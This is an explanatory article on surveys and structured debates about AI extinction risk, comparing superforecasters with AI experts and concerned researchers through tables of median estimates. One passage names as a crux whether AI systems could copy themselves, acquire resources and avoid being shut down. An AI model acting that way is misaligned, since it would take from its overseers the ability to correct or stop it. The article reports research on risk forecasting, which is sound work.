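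Individual forecasters were no more accurate than a simple rule that predicts no change, and their accuracy on short-term questions did not correlate with their estimates of long-term risk. Nobody can yet use a track record to decide whose estimate of extinction risk to trust. Experts and superforecasters both expected too little progress in AI. In July 2025 AI systems performed at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an outcome to which the experts had given a probability of 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%. The superforecasters, who gave much lower estimates of extinction risk, were therefore more surprised by AI progress. This weakens any argument for low risk that relies on slow progress, but not one that relies on AI being easy to control.

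### Two months of argument

Discussion in the 2022 tournament did not bring worried and sceptical participants to agreement. The median AI expert finished with a 12% probability that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100, and the median superforecaster with 2.13%. This suggests that they did not disagree merely because neither side knew the other's arguments, although some readers, including Scott Alexander, suspected that many participants had not had time to absorb the case for AI risk.

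The institute therefore ran a smaller and more intensive project in April and May 2023, which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had all put the probability of extinction by AI below 1% in the tournament. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended many of them. Participants read background material, debated in an online forum, and every two weeks had a call with someone from the other side in which each tried to summarise the other's view.

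They estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, but on a narrower definition than Bostrom's. The definition covered only human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with either fewer than a million people or a world economy of less than $1 trillion a year. A future in which AI systems rule over billions of surviving humans would not count.

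| | Sceptical group | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Median hours spent | 80 | 31 |
| Median at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Mean at the start | 0.54% | 28.4% |
| Mean at the end | 0.46% | 23.8% |
| Lowest and highest at the end | 0.0001% and 2% | 2.4% and 55% |

After eight weeks, the most worried sceptic still gave a lower estimate than the least worried member of the concerned group. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but argument was not the main reason. Three of the six attributed the change to how governments and the public had responded to AI after the release of GPT-4 that spring. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates and four lowered them.

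The disagreement does not seem to come from misunderstanding, because each group could list the other's best arguments in much the same words as the other group used. The participants then looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers by 2030 would change people's minds about the risk by 2100. One of the best was whether evaluators would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of participants by roughly 5%, from 22.7 to about 21.5 percentage points. The sceptics said such demonstrations would do more to change their minds than theoretical arguments would.

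The two groups disagreed much more about timing than about whether AI would eventually do great harm. Both thought AI had about a 90% chance of outperforming humans in almost all economically important mental work by 2100. But the concerned group's median forecast for when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Rosenberg and colleagues also asked about a broader set of bad outcomes, including extinction, the death of half the population and a severe fall in human well-being.

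| When one of the bad outcomes happens | Sceptical median | Concerned median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| At any time in those thousand years | 30% | 40% |

The columns do not add up exactly because each figure is a separate median. The sceptics' answer is about four times as high with no time limit as it is for this century, while the concerned group's answer hardly changes. A question that stops at 2100, like the Summit's, therefore puts two such groups much further apart than a question with no limit, like those in the 2020 and 2021 surveys.

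The remaining difference was in how people think about the future in general. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and thought a long chain of things would have to go wrong for everyone to die. Concerned participants started from what happened to less intelligent species after humans arrived, and thought survival would require many things to go right. Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary.

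The project was a limited test of persuasion because it involved only 22 people, whom the institute chose for their strong disagreement. Undecided people might have moved further. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tried a much lighter treatment on AI experts, most of them academic researchers. Each read one of four passages, chosen at random. Three were warnings about technology by well-known writers, and the fourth was a news article that did not mention extinction. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the most vivid warning had about the same effect as the news article. Only 87 people reached the last third of the questionnaire, about 22 per passage, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect.

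Field concludes that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with safety research. That may be true of machine learning researchers who have never looked into the subject, but it cannot explain the 2023 sceptics, who spent a median of 80 hours on it and still put the probability of existential catastrophe at 0.12%.

### Events and changes of mind

Events may change more minds than arguments do. The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys the same experts, superforecasters and members of the public repeatedly to track such changes. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists framing, selection and anchoring among the weaknesses of expert surveys, and suggests that a fixed panel may help separate real changes of mind from noise.

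In the summer of 2025 and again in spring 2026, the panel rated the impact AI would have by 2040 on a ten-level scale, with credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap between the two groups halved in nine months without an organized debate. Individual answers changed more than the averages, with about a quarter of the participants moving by more than a whole level, some up and some down.

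Groups that agree about the size of AI's impact can still disagree about its danger. In the 2026 round, 70% of superforecasters expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 58% of experts.

In the next round, in May and June 2026, experts estimated the chance of a catastrophe related to AI that kills more than 10% of all people within a five-year period. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert put the chance of this by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow until 2030, and at 10% if it is rapid. These experts include economists, policy researchers and industry leaders as well as AI scientists, so they are not a sample of the safety field. Two experts could agree about how dangerous each kind of progress would be and still give overall estimates of 2% and 10%, because they disagree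 about which kind is coming.
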